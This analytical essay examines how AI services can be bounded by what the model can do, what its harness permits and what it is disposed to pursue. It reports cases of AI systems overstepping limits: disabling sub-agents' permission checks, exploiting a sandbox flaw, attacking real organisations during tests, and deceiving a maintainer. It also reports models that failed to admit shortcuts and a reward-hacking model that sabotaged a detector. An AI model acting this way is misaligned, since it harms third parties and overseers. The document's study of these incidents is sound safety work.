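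Success on these questions shows little more than reading comprehension, because anyone with the abstract could answer them easily. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person with a search engine could find the same documents without the model. It would take a harder test to show whether a filtered model could combine many papers into a plan that a non-expert couldn't make.

The team also trained models on deliberately false biology, expecting this to make the true facts harder to learn later. It brought no clear benefit over filtering alone and often raised scores on the test. They suspect that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better.

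### Skills that depend on other skills

Data filtering starts with a general model and removes one subject. A bounded service seems to need the opposite, a model with one skill and little else. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) studied two obstacles to building such a model.

The first experiments used an artificial task for very small networks. Each input is a string of zeros and ones. There are four simple problems, and in each one the network has to determine whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even. Each problem has its own four positions, and a few extra bits at the start of the string indicate which problem to solve. In the composite problem, the network has to do the same for all sixteen positions together.

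Within two billion examples, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite problem when the training data also contained the simple problems, but none of the 40 did when it contained only the composite problem. This is probably because odd-or-even problems become exponentially harder as the number of positions grows. A network that has learned the four simple problems only has to combine their answers, rather than solve the sixteen-position problem directly. Networks with two internal layers learned faster than networks with one, which fits this explanation.

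So in practice, a network can learn some skills only as part of a broader set. If advanced translation is like this, nobody can build a first-rate Translator A by training on sentence pairs alone. Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived and don't know how strong the effect is in real tasks. They point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a large library of text.

The other obstacle arises when a developer trains a broad model and then tries to cut it down. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of these problems, then pruned them by deleting the units that mattered least to one family, hoping to keep that family's skills and remove the other's. Often, even after they had deleted as many units as they could without losing the wanted skill, a little more training recovered some of the unwanted one. The two skills shared units, though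 the amount of overlap varied between networks.

They had better results when they trained the network further on the wanted problem with a penalty that pushed whole units towards zero. They could then prune more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. This is encouraging, though the result comes from a toy network in which the researchers knew exactly which two skills to separate.

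They then pruned networks that recognise handwritten digits, to keep only the ability to recognise even digits, and a billion-parameter language model, to keep its performance on Python code. In both cases, pruning a general network was more efficient than training a small one from scratch. In the language model, after some recovery training, deleting units at random worked about as well as deleting those that seemed least relevant to Python, which suggests that the model had no separate set of "Python units".

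However, the team didn't test what else the pruned digit and language models could still do, and they list this as a limitation. The experiments show that a small model can keep a narrow skill, but to apply the capability criterion, we also need to know whether it has lost its other skills. Barnett expected commercial pressure to compress adapted models, but the toy results give some reason to doubt that compression alone would reliably remove capabilities the task doesn't need.

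Michaud and colleagues end by asking whether a general model is a large collection of separate skills. If it is, developers should in principle be able to extract the ones they want. But if its competence comes from a single unified method, a narrow model as strong as a general one may be very hard to make.

### When a failed test is evidence

Failed tests don't prove that a model cannot do something. If an evaluator tries a hundred prompts without success, a different prompt might still work. A poor harness can also hide an ability, as the CORE-Bench scores showed. A developer who concludes that a dangerous capability is absent may have missed it because the testers didn't try the right approach.

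This objection is unanswerable if the claim is that a model cannot do something however much effort goes into eliciting it. It is much weaker if the claim is limited to a budget *B*, because the evidence then depends on how thoroughly testers searched the elicitations possible within *B*. They can never search all of them, but some failed attempts are far more informative than others.

Fine-tuning is a better way than prompting to find out what a model can do. Prompting reveals a capability only if somebody thinks of the right prompt, whereas fine-tuning adjusts the weights directly towards correct answers and tends to remove refusals. In the pruning experiments, for example, the retraining was too brief to teach the composite problem from nothing, so when performance came back, some of the machinery for solving it must have survived the pruning.

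A comparison model helps even more. O'Brien and colleagues had one with the same architecture and the same amount of training, but without the filter. It could answer many of the questions that the filtered models couldn't, so the test wasn't simply too hard for models of that size. A failure to recover knowledge through fine-tuning would also mean little if the method had never succeeded on anything, but the same procedure brought back hidden knowledge in the circuit-broken models and got much less out of the filtered ones.

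The number of attempts matters too. If a model's true success rate is *r*, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls below 5% once *r* exceeds roughly 3/*n*. After 128 straight failures, one can be fairly confident that the rate is below about 2.3%. Wang and colleagues treat this as effectively zero, which is reasonable for their purposes but would be rash for a dangerous task. Someone who made 100 attempts at a 2% success rate would have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. To rule out a rate of one in a thousand, a tester needs about 3,000 consecutive failures.

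Their arithmetic of steps also suggests testing each step separately as a precaution. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time has about a 73% chance of failing all 128 attempts at the whole problem. It would look incapable, although modest improvements on each step would make it fairly capable. Separate tests would show whether a model can't do most of the steps, and so is a long way from the capability, or sometimes manages each of them, and so may need only a short training run to gain it.

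With all of this in place, a failed test can be strong evidence that a model cannot do a specific task. The evidence is strongest when combined with knowledge of how the developer built the model, as in the filtering study. It is usually weaker for the largest general models, because hardly anyone can afford to train a second copy for comparison and outsiders often don't know what was in the training data.

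A bound based on what the weights can do also weakens over time. When someone publishes a better prompting method or a cheaper way to fine-tune, people can elicit more capability from the same weights on the same budget, so a claim about those weights that was true last year may be false today.

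## Bounded by what the deployment permits

A better prompting method can get more out of a model, but it can't supply a network connection that the harness lacks. Placing the bound in the deployment is attractive because the vendor only has to know what can happen to the model's outputs, which it partly controls, rather than discover everything the weights can do.

### The parts of a harness

A harness has at least seven parts that can limit a service. The table shows how they might look in Translator B and Translator C, which run on the same general model. The numbers are invented.

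| Part of the harness | Translator B | Translator C |
|---|---|---|
| What enters | System prompt and lease | System prompt, lease, web pages, files and mail |
| Form of the output | Any text | Any text, including requests to use tools |
| Tools and credentials | None | Web search, a mail account and the client's folder |
| Memory between jobs | None | Anything saved in the folder |
| Running time | One call to the model | Up to 200 calls |
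| Spending | The cost of one call | Up to $20 per lease |
| Who acts on the result | The customer | The customer, the client's lawyer and anyone else who gets an email |

The vendor doesn't write everything that enters the model. A lease could contain a hidden instruction to email the client's files to a stranger, an attack researchers call prompt injection. In Translator B, the hidden instruction can only change the translation. Translator C has a mail account and also reads web pages, so anyone who can publish a page can attempt the attack.

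The harness can accept any text as output, or only items from a fixed list. Ordinary software can check an output against the list without interpreting it, so this kind of limit is very dependable.

A tool's credentials determine what an agent can do with it. A mail account that can only save drafts is much safer than one that can send them. A tool that runs code is harder to limit, because the model can write programs that do the work of many other tools. A plain list of tools can therefore mislead readers about what the agent can do. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), a framework for governing AI agents, instead classifies agents by their "capabilities", which it defines as the actions they can carry out with their tools and resources, such as running code or modifying documents. But an agent loses such a capability when someone removes the tool, even if the model's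 weights stay the same, so the deployment limits these capabilities.

A model without memory starts every job from the same state. If it can save notes, what it writes on Monday can influence what it does on Friday, and a limit on the length of each job no longer limits the length of the whole project.

A bounded service also has to stop, and either the model or the harness can stop it. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.1, a general model it released in September 2026, on a benchmark that measures how far a model can get in exploiting software flaws. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), each attempt had a limit of 300 turns. In one version of the test, the model could end its attempt early. In the other, the harness prompted it to keep trying if it stopped early without full success. Only the 300-turn limit would end an attempt regardless of which model was being tested.

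Spending limits cover money and computing power. They have to apply to the service as a whole because some agents can start other agents, and a limit of $20 per agent does not cap the total if the number of agents is unlimited.

The recipients of the output are the hardest part to control, because a vendor can choose who receives it but not what they do with it.

### The set of possible effects

The deployment criterion requires that no output have effects outside the task. We propose defining a service's deployment bound as the set of effects that some possible output could cause through the harness, though this definition is not standard.

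Let *S* be the set of all output sequences the harness will accept during a run, and let *e*(*s*) be the effects that follow if the model produces *s*. The deployment bound is the set *E* = {*e*(*s*) : *s* in *S*}. The service meets the deployment criterion if *E* contains nothing outside the task.

This definition doesn't include the weights. They determine which sequence in *S* the model produces, but the effects of every sequence in *S* are in *E*. So if *E* is small, the bound holds for any weights, including untested ones.

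The essay *AI Safety Is a Category Error* gives the example of a system that takes a picture of food and can output only "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". It doesn't matter how intelligent the model inside is, because it can only choose between those two labels. Even a superintelligent model that wanted to take over the world could do nothing towards that goal except mislabel pictures.

A small set of effects can still include a terrible one, so a vendor has to check the set's contents as well as its size. If an engineer connected the same two outputs to a valve on a chlorine tank, *E* would still have two members for each picture, but one of them could kill people.

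One way to work out what is in *E* is to imagine a hostile programmer typing the outputs in the model's place. In the hot dog app she can give wrong answers. In Translator B she can send the customer any text she likes. In Translator C she can also mail the client's files to a stranger or overwrite them.

A vendor can actually run much of this test by using a program to send the worst outputs anyone can think of through the harness. The vendor doesn't need to elicit anything from the model, because the result doesn't depend on what the model would do. This avoids a problem with the capability criterion, which is that someone with a larger budget might always elicit something new. The difficulty under the deployment criterion is finding every path from an output to the outside world.

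The definition overstates the risk that a system will reveal secrets. Under it, Translator B could output the password to somebody's bank account, because the password is a string of characters, but a model that had never received the password could produce it only by luck. For secrets, it makes more sense to ask, as Drexler did, what information reached the model in training and use.

### Hard limits, instructions and filters

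The hostile programmer also shows why hard limits and instructions differ so much. She can't reach the network if the harness has no connection to it, but she can ignore an instruction in the system prompt to "only translate". The system prompt is part of the harness, but it removes nothing from *E*, so it bounds the service only through the model's disposition to obey.

Instructions can still be useful. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat product, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved how the model handled harmful requests. But this is evidence about how one model responds to instructions, so a vendor who replaced that model would have to test again.

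A filter that rejects any output longer than 500 characters is a hard limit, because a program can count characters without error. A filter for dangerous advice falls between a hard limit and an instruction, because it has to judge what a text means, usually by using another trained model. If that second model flags an output, software blocks it, whatever the main model was disposed to do. But the second model can miss dangerous outputs, so *E* contains the effects of every output that the filter would let through, and nobody can list those in advance.

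Requiring human approval is also only partly a hard limit. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2023) suggests that an advanced agent might have to request permission before it uses the internet, spends money, runs code or creates new copies of itself. Software can force the agent to wait for an answer, but the answer comes from a person, who may approve requests without reading them after handling dozens that day.

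### One set of weights, two products

In September 2026 Anthropic released the same model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it describes as "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is available to the general public and has additional safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Direct access to Mythos 5.1 is limited to people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

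Its cybersecurity filter works in two stages. A probe monitors the network's internal activity during every conversation and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then examines the flagged conversations, and the results from both stages determine whether the system blocks them. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests.

The filter fired so consistently in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests that Fable 5.1 scored almost the same as Opus 4.8, and the company therefore didn't report separate results for Fable 5.1. With those safeguards off, Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber performance of any model Anthropic had released. The two products have the same weights, so they don't differ on the capability criterion, but Fable 5.1 is considerably more restricted on the deployment criterion, provided that the filter works.

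Most of the published evidence comes from the company itself. Anthropic released an earlier pair with the same arrangement in June 2026. Its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general method of getting past the safeguards, and did not find one. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them slow and costly enough to detect before anyone uses them at scale. It also describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1's safeguards as extremely difficult but possible.

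The cybersecurity filter is therefore much stronger than an instruction and weaker than a missing network connection. It also depends partly on the model's weights, because the probe reads the internal activity of one particular network. A developer who changed the model would presumably have to train a new probe.

The same Mythos 5.1 weights also run in Claude Security, a much narrower product that scans a company's code for vulnerabilities and suggests repairs for people to review. Every customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it, including those without direct access to the model. Anthropic is evidently willing to rely on the narrower harness where it would otherwise vet the customer.

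### A narrow type and a wide channel

Anthropic's documentation also states that its Claude models output only text. We can infer little about an output's effects from its type until we know what will read it. Text-only output is a tight restriction for a system that would otherwise control a robot arm directly, but Mythos 5.1 achieved its cybersecurity results by outputting text that a harness ran as commands.

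A type is narrow if it is simple to describe, and a channel is wide if it can carry many different messages. Text is a narrow type and a very wide channel. Even if a model had only ten reasonable choices for each word, it could write 10¹⁰⁰ different 100-word paragraphs. These would include translations, working programs, medical advice and attempts to persuade the reader to do something.

Drexler's description of translation as a function from string to string is less restrictive than it appears, because people act on the output. Suppose Translator B, whose harness has no tools, changes the notice period in a Portuguese lease from 90 days to 30. The customer signs the English version, gives 30 days' notice and owes two extra months of rent. The customer would struggle to notice the error without being able to read the original.

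It is harder to say how much a model could achieve by deliberate persuasion. In a simulated influence campaign, Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The model scored within the range the company associates with its second tier of risk for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the targets were simulated people and the test appeared so easy that it could not distinguish between strong models. The result is a reason to take persuasion seriously but poor evidence about what the model could persuade a real customer to do.

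A vendor can narrow a text channel by limiting who reads the output or what they can do in response. For example, a second translator could check the lease before the customer signs it. The check costs money, and the vendor may have bought the AI system to avoid paying a translator.

### Safety in context

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made the best-known case for looking at deployment rather than at the model alone. They argue that, with a few exceptions, a question about safety can't be answered without specifying the context in which people will use the model.

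The main example is phishing, in which an attacker sends an email to trick someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email might say that a project deadline is approaching and ask the recipient to open a file, and a colleague could send the same message. The harm is in the file, which the model is never shown, so a model would have to refuse to write any emails to reliably avoid writing phishing emails.

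They find the same problem with disinformation. A model that never wrote anything false could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would then add the misleading context. This would be quite effective, since research they cite found that true but misleading social media posts did 50 times as much to increase vaccine hesitancy as false ones. They conclude that making a model nobody can misuse is "like trying to make a computer that can't be used for bad things".

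Their biology example has held up less well. In 2024 they argued that information about making pathogens was already online and that the practical steps were the hard part for a terrorist, though they accepted that AI might help with those. Anthropic now judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon.

But Anthropic's response fits their argument fairly well. They had predicted that the only way to ensure a model didn't help bioterrorists was for it to refuse to help with any bioengineering. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it put the model behind a filter that sent most requests about biology and chemistry to the older Opus 4.8, and it admitted that this would also redirect legitimate research requests.

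The phishing example also counts against relying on the vendor's harness. An output filter processes the same innocent-looking email as the model and has no more information about the attachment. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences further downstream, where attackers use the outputs. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of malicious web addresses, which work whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Their argument shows that safety depends on deployment in a broad sense that includes other people's mail servers, but not that a vendor can bound a text service by adjusting its own product.

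Unlike the model, a vendor can look at everything a customer has asked for. Narayanan and Kapoor think it is far easier to identify malicious accounts afterwards, from hundreds of requests, than to judge each request as it arrives. Anthropic now keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This helps stop repeated misuse, but it can't undo the effects of the first successful attempt.

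*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's sweeping title. It argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted part of this. They agree that models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context, and they say their argument is weaker for accidents than for misuse.

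The better reason to care about the model itself is that deployments change. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone can write a new harness without the old restrictions, and the only bounds left are those in the weights.

### Capabilities within reach

Sharkey and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, distinguish three kinds of capability. The distinction is useful for describing what changes when a deployment changes.

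*Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of resources and opportunities to affect the world. *Contextual capabilities* are what it can do with its current access. *Reachable capabilities* are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do after using its current access to gain more access.

A chatbot in cold storage has the absolute capability to chat but not the contextual one, since nobody has loaded it onto a computer. Sharkey and colleagues illustrate reachable capabilities with a language model that can't add two six-digit numbers unaided. If it can browse the web, the addition is within its reach because it can find an online calculator.

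During pre-training, a model's absolute capabilities may grow enormously while its contextual and reachable capabilities remain small, because each output is only a prediction that the training algorithm scores. A developer can therefore produce a very capable model before anyone has given it a way to affect much.

Absolute capabilities correspond only roughly to the capability criterion, because Sharkey and colleagues treat the system prompt and any attached database as part of the system. Changing the prompt can therefore change what they call the system's absolute capabilities, since a model can learn so much from its input. Their example is a system that acquires hacking skills from software documentation in its prompt.

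A vendor who lists only the effects of today's tools describes contextual capabilities and will usually underestimate *E*. For example, Translator C might use its web and mail access to sign up for an online service that runs code, even though the vendor never listed code execution as a tool. The set *E* includes the effects of such chains of outputs, even if the present model isn't competent enough to carry them out.

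These chains can include people. Sharkey and colleagues describe a hypothetical dangerous system whose only contact with the world is exchanging messages with researchers through a single terminal. If it is capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access. Its contextual capabilities would be small, but its reachable capabilities would be dangerously large. The same reasoning applies to any service that sends text to someone who can change its permissions.

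### How a deployment bound lapses

Adding a tool is the simplest way to lose a deployment bound. If Translator B's vendor gives it web, mail and file access, it becomes Translator C. Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to expand a system's access to the world, and another whenever someone changes the database the system uses. This seems right because, in filtering experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, models that lacked biological knowledge could use it as soon as it appeared in the prompt.

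A deployment setting can give the same weights different bounds for different users. When Anthropic announced Fable 5, it planned to give selected biology researchers a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. This is a reasonable way to serve legitimate researchers, but it makes the bounds only as reliable as the vetting and account security.

Sometimes the model can change the setting it is deployed in. Anthropic's internal monitoring found very rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 started other agents with their permission checks disabled. The checks were software, but the model's outputs could switch them off. A restriction that the model can remove is not a hard limit, even if it works perfectly until then.

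Hard limits can also have flaws. An outside tester observed Mythos 5.1 exploiting a flaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, to read files it wasn't supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but it illustrates how a flawed limit holds only for models that can't find the flaw. As models get better at finding vulnerabilities, a vendor who wants a bound that holds for any weights will need simpler harnesses with less room for flaws.

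A copy of the weights does not include the harness. A thief who steals the model behind Fable 5.1 gets the weights without the filter, the spending limits or the monitoring. Sharkey and colleagues expect the most capable and expensive models to be the most attractive targets for theft, and note that future systems might be able to copy themselves out. The models that most need a deployment bound may therefore be the most likely to lose it. Sharkey and colleagues recommend that developers keep track of every copy of such a model.

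A deployment can also lack a bound that its operators believe is in place. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during tests. The tests were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret information on another machine in a fictional scenario. The prompt stated that the environment was a simulation with no internet access. Internet access was in fact available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside company that provided the environment, and neither company knew.

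The statement in the prompt was a false description of a hard limit, not an actual limit or an instruction. It may have made matters worse, because it gave the models a reason to treat any real system they found as part of the exercise. Anthropic says the models might have behaved differently if they had been told in the prompt that they did have internet access.

Anthropic had run these tests without the filters and monitoring it uses in its public products, to measure what the underlying models could do. This made the supposed isolation especially important. The earliest incident was in April, but the company discovered all three only in late July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs. It began the review after OpenAI disclosed its own July incident, which involved the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached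 hadn't noticed anything.

A technician could have found the open connection without understanding the models, by trying to load an outside web page from each test machine before the first run. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

With the connection open, whether the tests stayed within the exercise depended largely on how each model behaved. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company's systems, but continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet but concluded that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked.

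Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents, and it considers them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". That fairly describes how the models got onto the internet, but it is a less convincing explanation of why Opus 4.7 kept going after recognising that the company was real.

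## Bounded by what the system is disposed to pursue

When Opus 4.7 kept going, it had a working connection, enough skill to use it and a task that the intrusion would help it complete. Only a situation like that reveals much about a system's dispositions. If the connection had been closed or the model less skilled, nothing would have happened, and nobody would have learned how the model behaves when it can break into a real company.

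The disposition criterion therefore needs a working definition that includes opportunity. A system has an *opportunity* for an out-of-scope action when it can take the action, the harness permits it, and the action would help with something the system is pursuing, usually the assigned task. The *disposition rate* is the share of opportunities in which the system takes the action. A service is bounded on the disposition criterion if this rate is low enough for its use.

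"Permits" means only that no hard limit prevents the action. It can't mean "authorises", because an authorised action would be within scope. In this sense, a bank clerk with a key is permitted to open the vault at midnight, even though the bank forbids it.

### Clean records without opportunities

Suppose a share *q* of a service's runs each contain one opportunity for a violation, and the system takes a share *d* of those opportunities. The share of all runs with a violation is then *q* × *d*, which is zero if *q* is zero, whatever *d* is.

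Translator B has no mail account, so it could translate a million leases without emailing a stranger. That record would be no evidence of how often the same weights would email strangers in Translator C. Even Translator C's own record may be weaker evidence than it appears. If it handles 1,000 leases without emailing a stranger, but doing so would have helped with only 20 of them, the vendor has 20 relevant observations.

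Reviews of past behaviour have the same problem. Anthropic later searched its records for incidents like the three it had disclosed in July. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The company found four incidents in all. Dividing four by 9.2 million could understate how often the model attacks when it has the chance, because a transcript that merely contains a web address may have given it no opportunity to attack anything.

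Testers often give a model an opportunity to cheat by making the legitimate task very hard and leaving an illegitimate shortcut open. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this kind that the company built after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI took the hardest problems from a cybersecurity benchmark and planted a second copy of each answer in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. Reaching the planted copy took about as much skill as solving the benchmark's easier problems, so a model that failed the assigned problem might still have been able to cheat.

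A test like this covers only the temptations its designers thought of. A system pursuing something unexpected might never get an opportunity to act on it in their tests. Testers also can't rely on asking the model what it did. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that every model it had tested for out-of-scope shortcuts had attempted them, and that the models did not reliably admit this when asked.

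### Limited goals, obedience and no stable goals

"Bounded dispositions" can mean that a system's goals are limited in time and scope, that it obeys whatever scope it is given, or that it has no stable goals at all. A system can have one of these properties without the others.

Drexler relied on limited goals. These remove a system's reason to gather resources for later use, but it still has a reason to take forbidden shortcuts on its current task. In an AISI test in July 2026, agents had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, a task with a clear end. Some of them took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that, fundamentally, the agents did this to complete the task. Drexler would reply that a properly bounded objective also penalises side effects. That is fair, but it means that a bounded objective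 needs more than a clear end.

Instructions limit an obedient system only as well as they define its scope. OpenAI notes that the prompt in AISI's test identified the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explicitly cover how they could use the open internet, which AISI had made available for downloading tools. OpenAI finds that misaligned behaviour in coding generally comes from being too eager to finish the task and from treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. A system with the second habit could follow every written rule and still do something its operator had not thought to forbid.

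The wording of the instructions can make a large difference. In a later AISI simulation, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 samples (12%) when the instructions did not mention whether internet access was in scope. When AISI disallowed internet access more explicitly, the count fell to 2 of 500 (0.4%), so the model was responding to the stated scope, although not perfectly.

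A system with no stable goals does not work towards anything from one run to the next, so it is unlikely to carry out a long-running secret plan. But its next prompt can still give it a bad goal, and pursuing that goal can do damage within a single run.

These properties also need different tests. To test whether a system's goals are limited, a tester can leave it with time and money after it has finished its task and see if it stops. To test obedience, the tester can change the stated scope and check whether the behaviour changes with it. To test for stable goals, the tester could put the same weights in many roles and look for any goal the system pursues in all of them.

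### Weights, prompt and role

A *base model* is a general model that has been through pre-training but not post-training. In his 2023 reassessment, Drexler wrote that base models can play people with very different psychologies and moods but have only weak tendencies towards any particular persona. In his experience, the base version of GPT-4 quickly drifted from whatever persona it started with. He thought it was more likely to imitate an internet message board than one person. On this view, the text in a base model's context largely determines which goals it appears to pursue.

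A participant in the 2023 LessWrong discussion of Barnett's argument made the opposite forecast, that the goals of future systems would lie increasingly in the weights rather than in the prompt. He reasoned that training may produce goals nobody intended, and that AI companies were already trying to put values into the weights through post-training. He expected that by the time a model could deceive its developers about its goals, its values would be basically the same whatever the prompt.

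These views conflict less than they seem to. Drexler was describing base models, while most products run on post-trained ones, and he accepted that ChatGPT had a more stable persona. The other writer accepted that some of GPT-4's values came from its prompt. For services, the disagreement that matters is about how far a prompt can still change a model's behaviour after heavy post-training.

OpenAI's tests in simulated workplaces provide some evidence. The company measured how often its models caused unintended outcomes, such as unauthorised purchases or data leaks, in tasks that always had a safe solution. It then added a *confirmation policy*, an instruction on when to stop and ask the user. The rate fell from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. Astra showed most of its caution in these tasks without the instruction, as expected from the forecast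 about weights. OpenAI also says that its alignment work now covers all of training, starting with the composition of the pre-training data.

Two findings suggest that a system's dispositions don't depend on its weights alone. A change in wording between AISI's two versions of the scope reduced the same model's violations by a factor of 30. After the July incident, OpenAI found that a different harness and system prompt could cut the measured propensity more than a hundredfold.

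A disposition rate is better treated as depending on both the weights and the context. Saying that a disposition lies in the weights then means that its rate changes little across contexts. The same model's rate of unauthorised purchases can be stable across contexts while its rate of attacks on out-of-scope servers varies substantially.

The role a model takes on is part of this context, but the operator may not have chosen it deliberately. A prompt that sets a hacking exercise casts the model as an attacker whose job is to break into computers, while a translation request suggests a quite different character. Training also affects which role a model takes on when the prompt leaves the role open, and the effect can be surprising.

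### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that training a model on a narrow task can change its conduct outside that task. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant provides code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code.

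On a small set of selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The fine-tuned model's rate was lower on a broader set of questions.

Comparison models trained on secure code did not show the effect, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. Models trained on the same insecure code did not show it either when the user in each example had asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The code was equally flawed in both sets of insecure examples, but only the original set showed an assistant doing something harmful without the user's knowledge. A natural explanation is that the model learned to be the kind of assistant that would do this, and then answered the other questions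 in that character.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by a team at OpenAI, supports this explanation. The team identified patterns of internal activity that resembled a "toxic persona", and adjusting these patterns increased or reduced the misaligned behaviour. Further fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. In the version of the original research published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley and colleagues reported misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for some models.

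These experiments mostly measured how models answered questions rather than what they did when given an opportunity to act. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, tested behavior more directly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real training environments where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and also became willing to cooperate with malicious users and sabotage other work. When asked to help build a detector for such cheating, it attempted to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

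Ordinary safety training on chat conversations then made this model behave well in chat, but the model still misbehaved in tasks where it could act. A vendor could therefore test a model through something like Translator B, see nothing wrong, and find the problem only after giving the model Translator C's tools.

The researchers also found a simple remedy, which was to describe cheating as acceptable in the training prompt. The model still learned to cheat but mostly did not become misaligned elsewhere. This fits the comparison with the security class, since in both cases the stated context changed what the behaviour implied about the assistant.

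A vendor adapting a general model to one task cannot rely on narrow training data to change the model's dispositions only narrowly. Most fine-tuning data doesn't show an assistant secretly harming its user, so there is no reason to expect this result from ordinary translation data. But if a vendor rewards fast translations, and accidentally rewards some that skip difficult clauses, the model may learn a more general disposition than skipping clauses.

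### What AISI observed in July

The incident described in AISI's August report is unusual because it involved the real internet and several models. AISI was comparing two simulated networks as tests of hacking skill. It ran seven models 122 times in total, with internet access deliberately enabled and the developers' cybersecurity filters switched off. In 10 of those runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and deceive its maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that the agents had caused real-world harm.

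Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. The other two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. From these figures we can work out the number of runs affected for each model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero in the last row is weak evidence that the other models are better behaved. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaved in 21% of runs would have about a 12% chance of not misbehaving in any of nine runs. Some of these models may also have lacked the skill to try.

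The runs also differed in how much an agent stood to gain by going beyond the task's intended scope. A mistake in the prompt led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task any other way. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, but says this doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed.

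The runs were also not independent of each other. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. AISI says that the 19 actions came mainly from one sustained line of activity. The 21% is therefore a fair summary of those 43 runs but a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would do the same elsewhere.

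### Attempted and completed attacks

AISI then built a simulation of the same kind of situation, in which other AI models stand in for the internet and the tested model cannot reach any real system. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports the main result, which AISI published in September. GPT-5.5 never completed an out-of-scope attack, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and the pre-release Astra in 29.2%. These figures are separate from AISI's earlier findings in OpenAI's system card, the 60 of 499 samples.

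It is tempting to conclude that Astra is between four and five times as inclined to attack as Sol. But a model completes an attack only if it attempts one and succeeds:

completion rate = attempt rate × success rate per attempt

Here is how the published rates could arise from a less inclined but more skilled model. The attempt and success rates are invented.

| Model | Attempts an attack | Succeeds when it tries | Completes an attack |
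|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 10% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36.5% | 80% | 29.2% |

Astra is certainly more skilled than Sol. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, December 2026) reported on a much harder AISI test, in which models had to take control of a well-defended simulated company network. Astra succeeded in every completed run and Sol in none. A lack of skill could also partly explain GPT-5.5's clean record in the September test.

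Skill is probably not the whole explanation, however. AISI's summary of the September post says that Astra conducted unsanctioned attack *activity*, which includes more than completed attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models. To separate skill from disposition, testers need to publish attempts as well as completed attacks, and to count an attempt from the first clear out-of-scope step.

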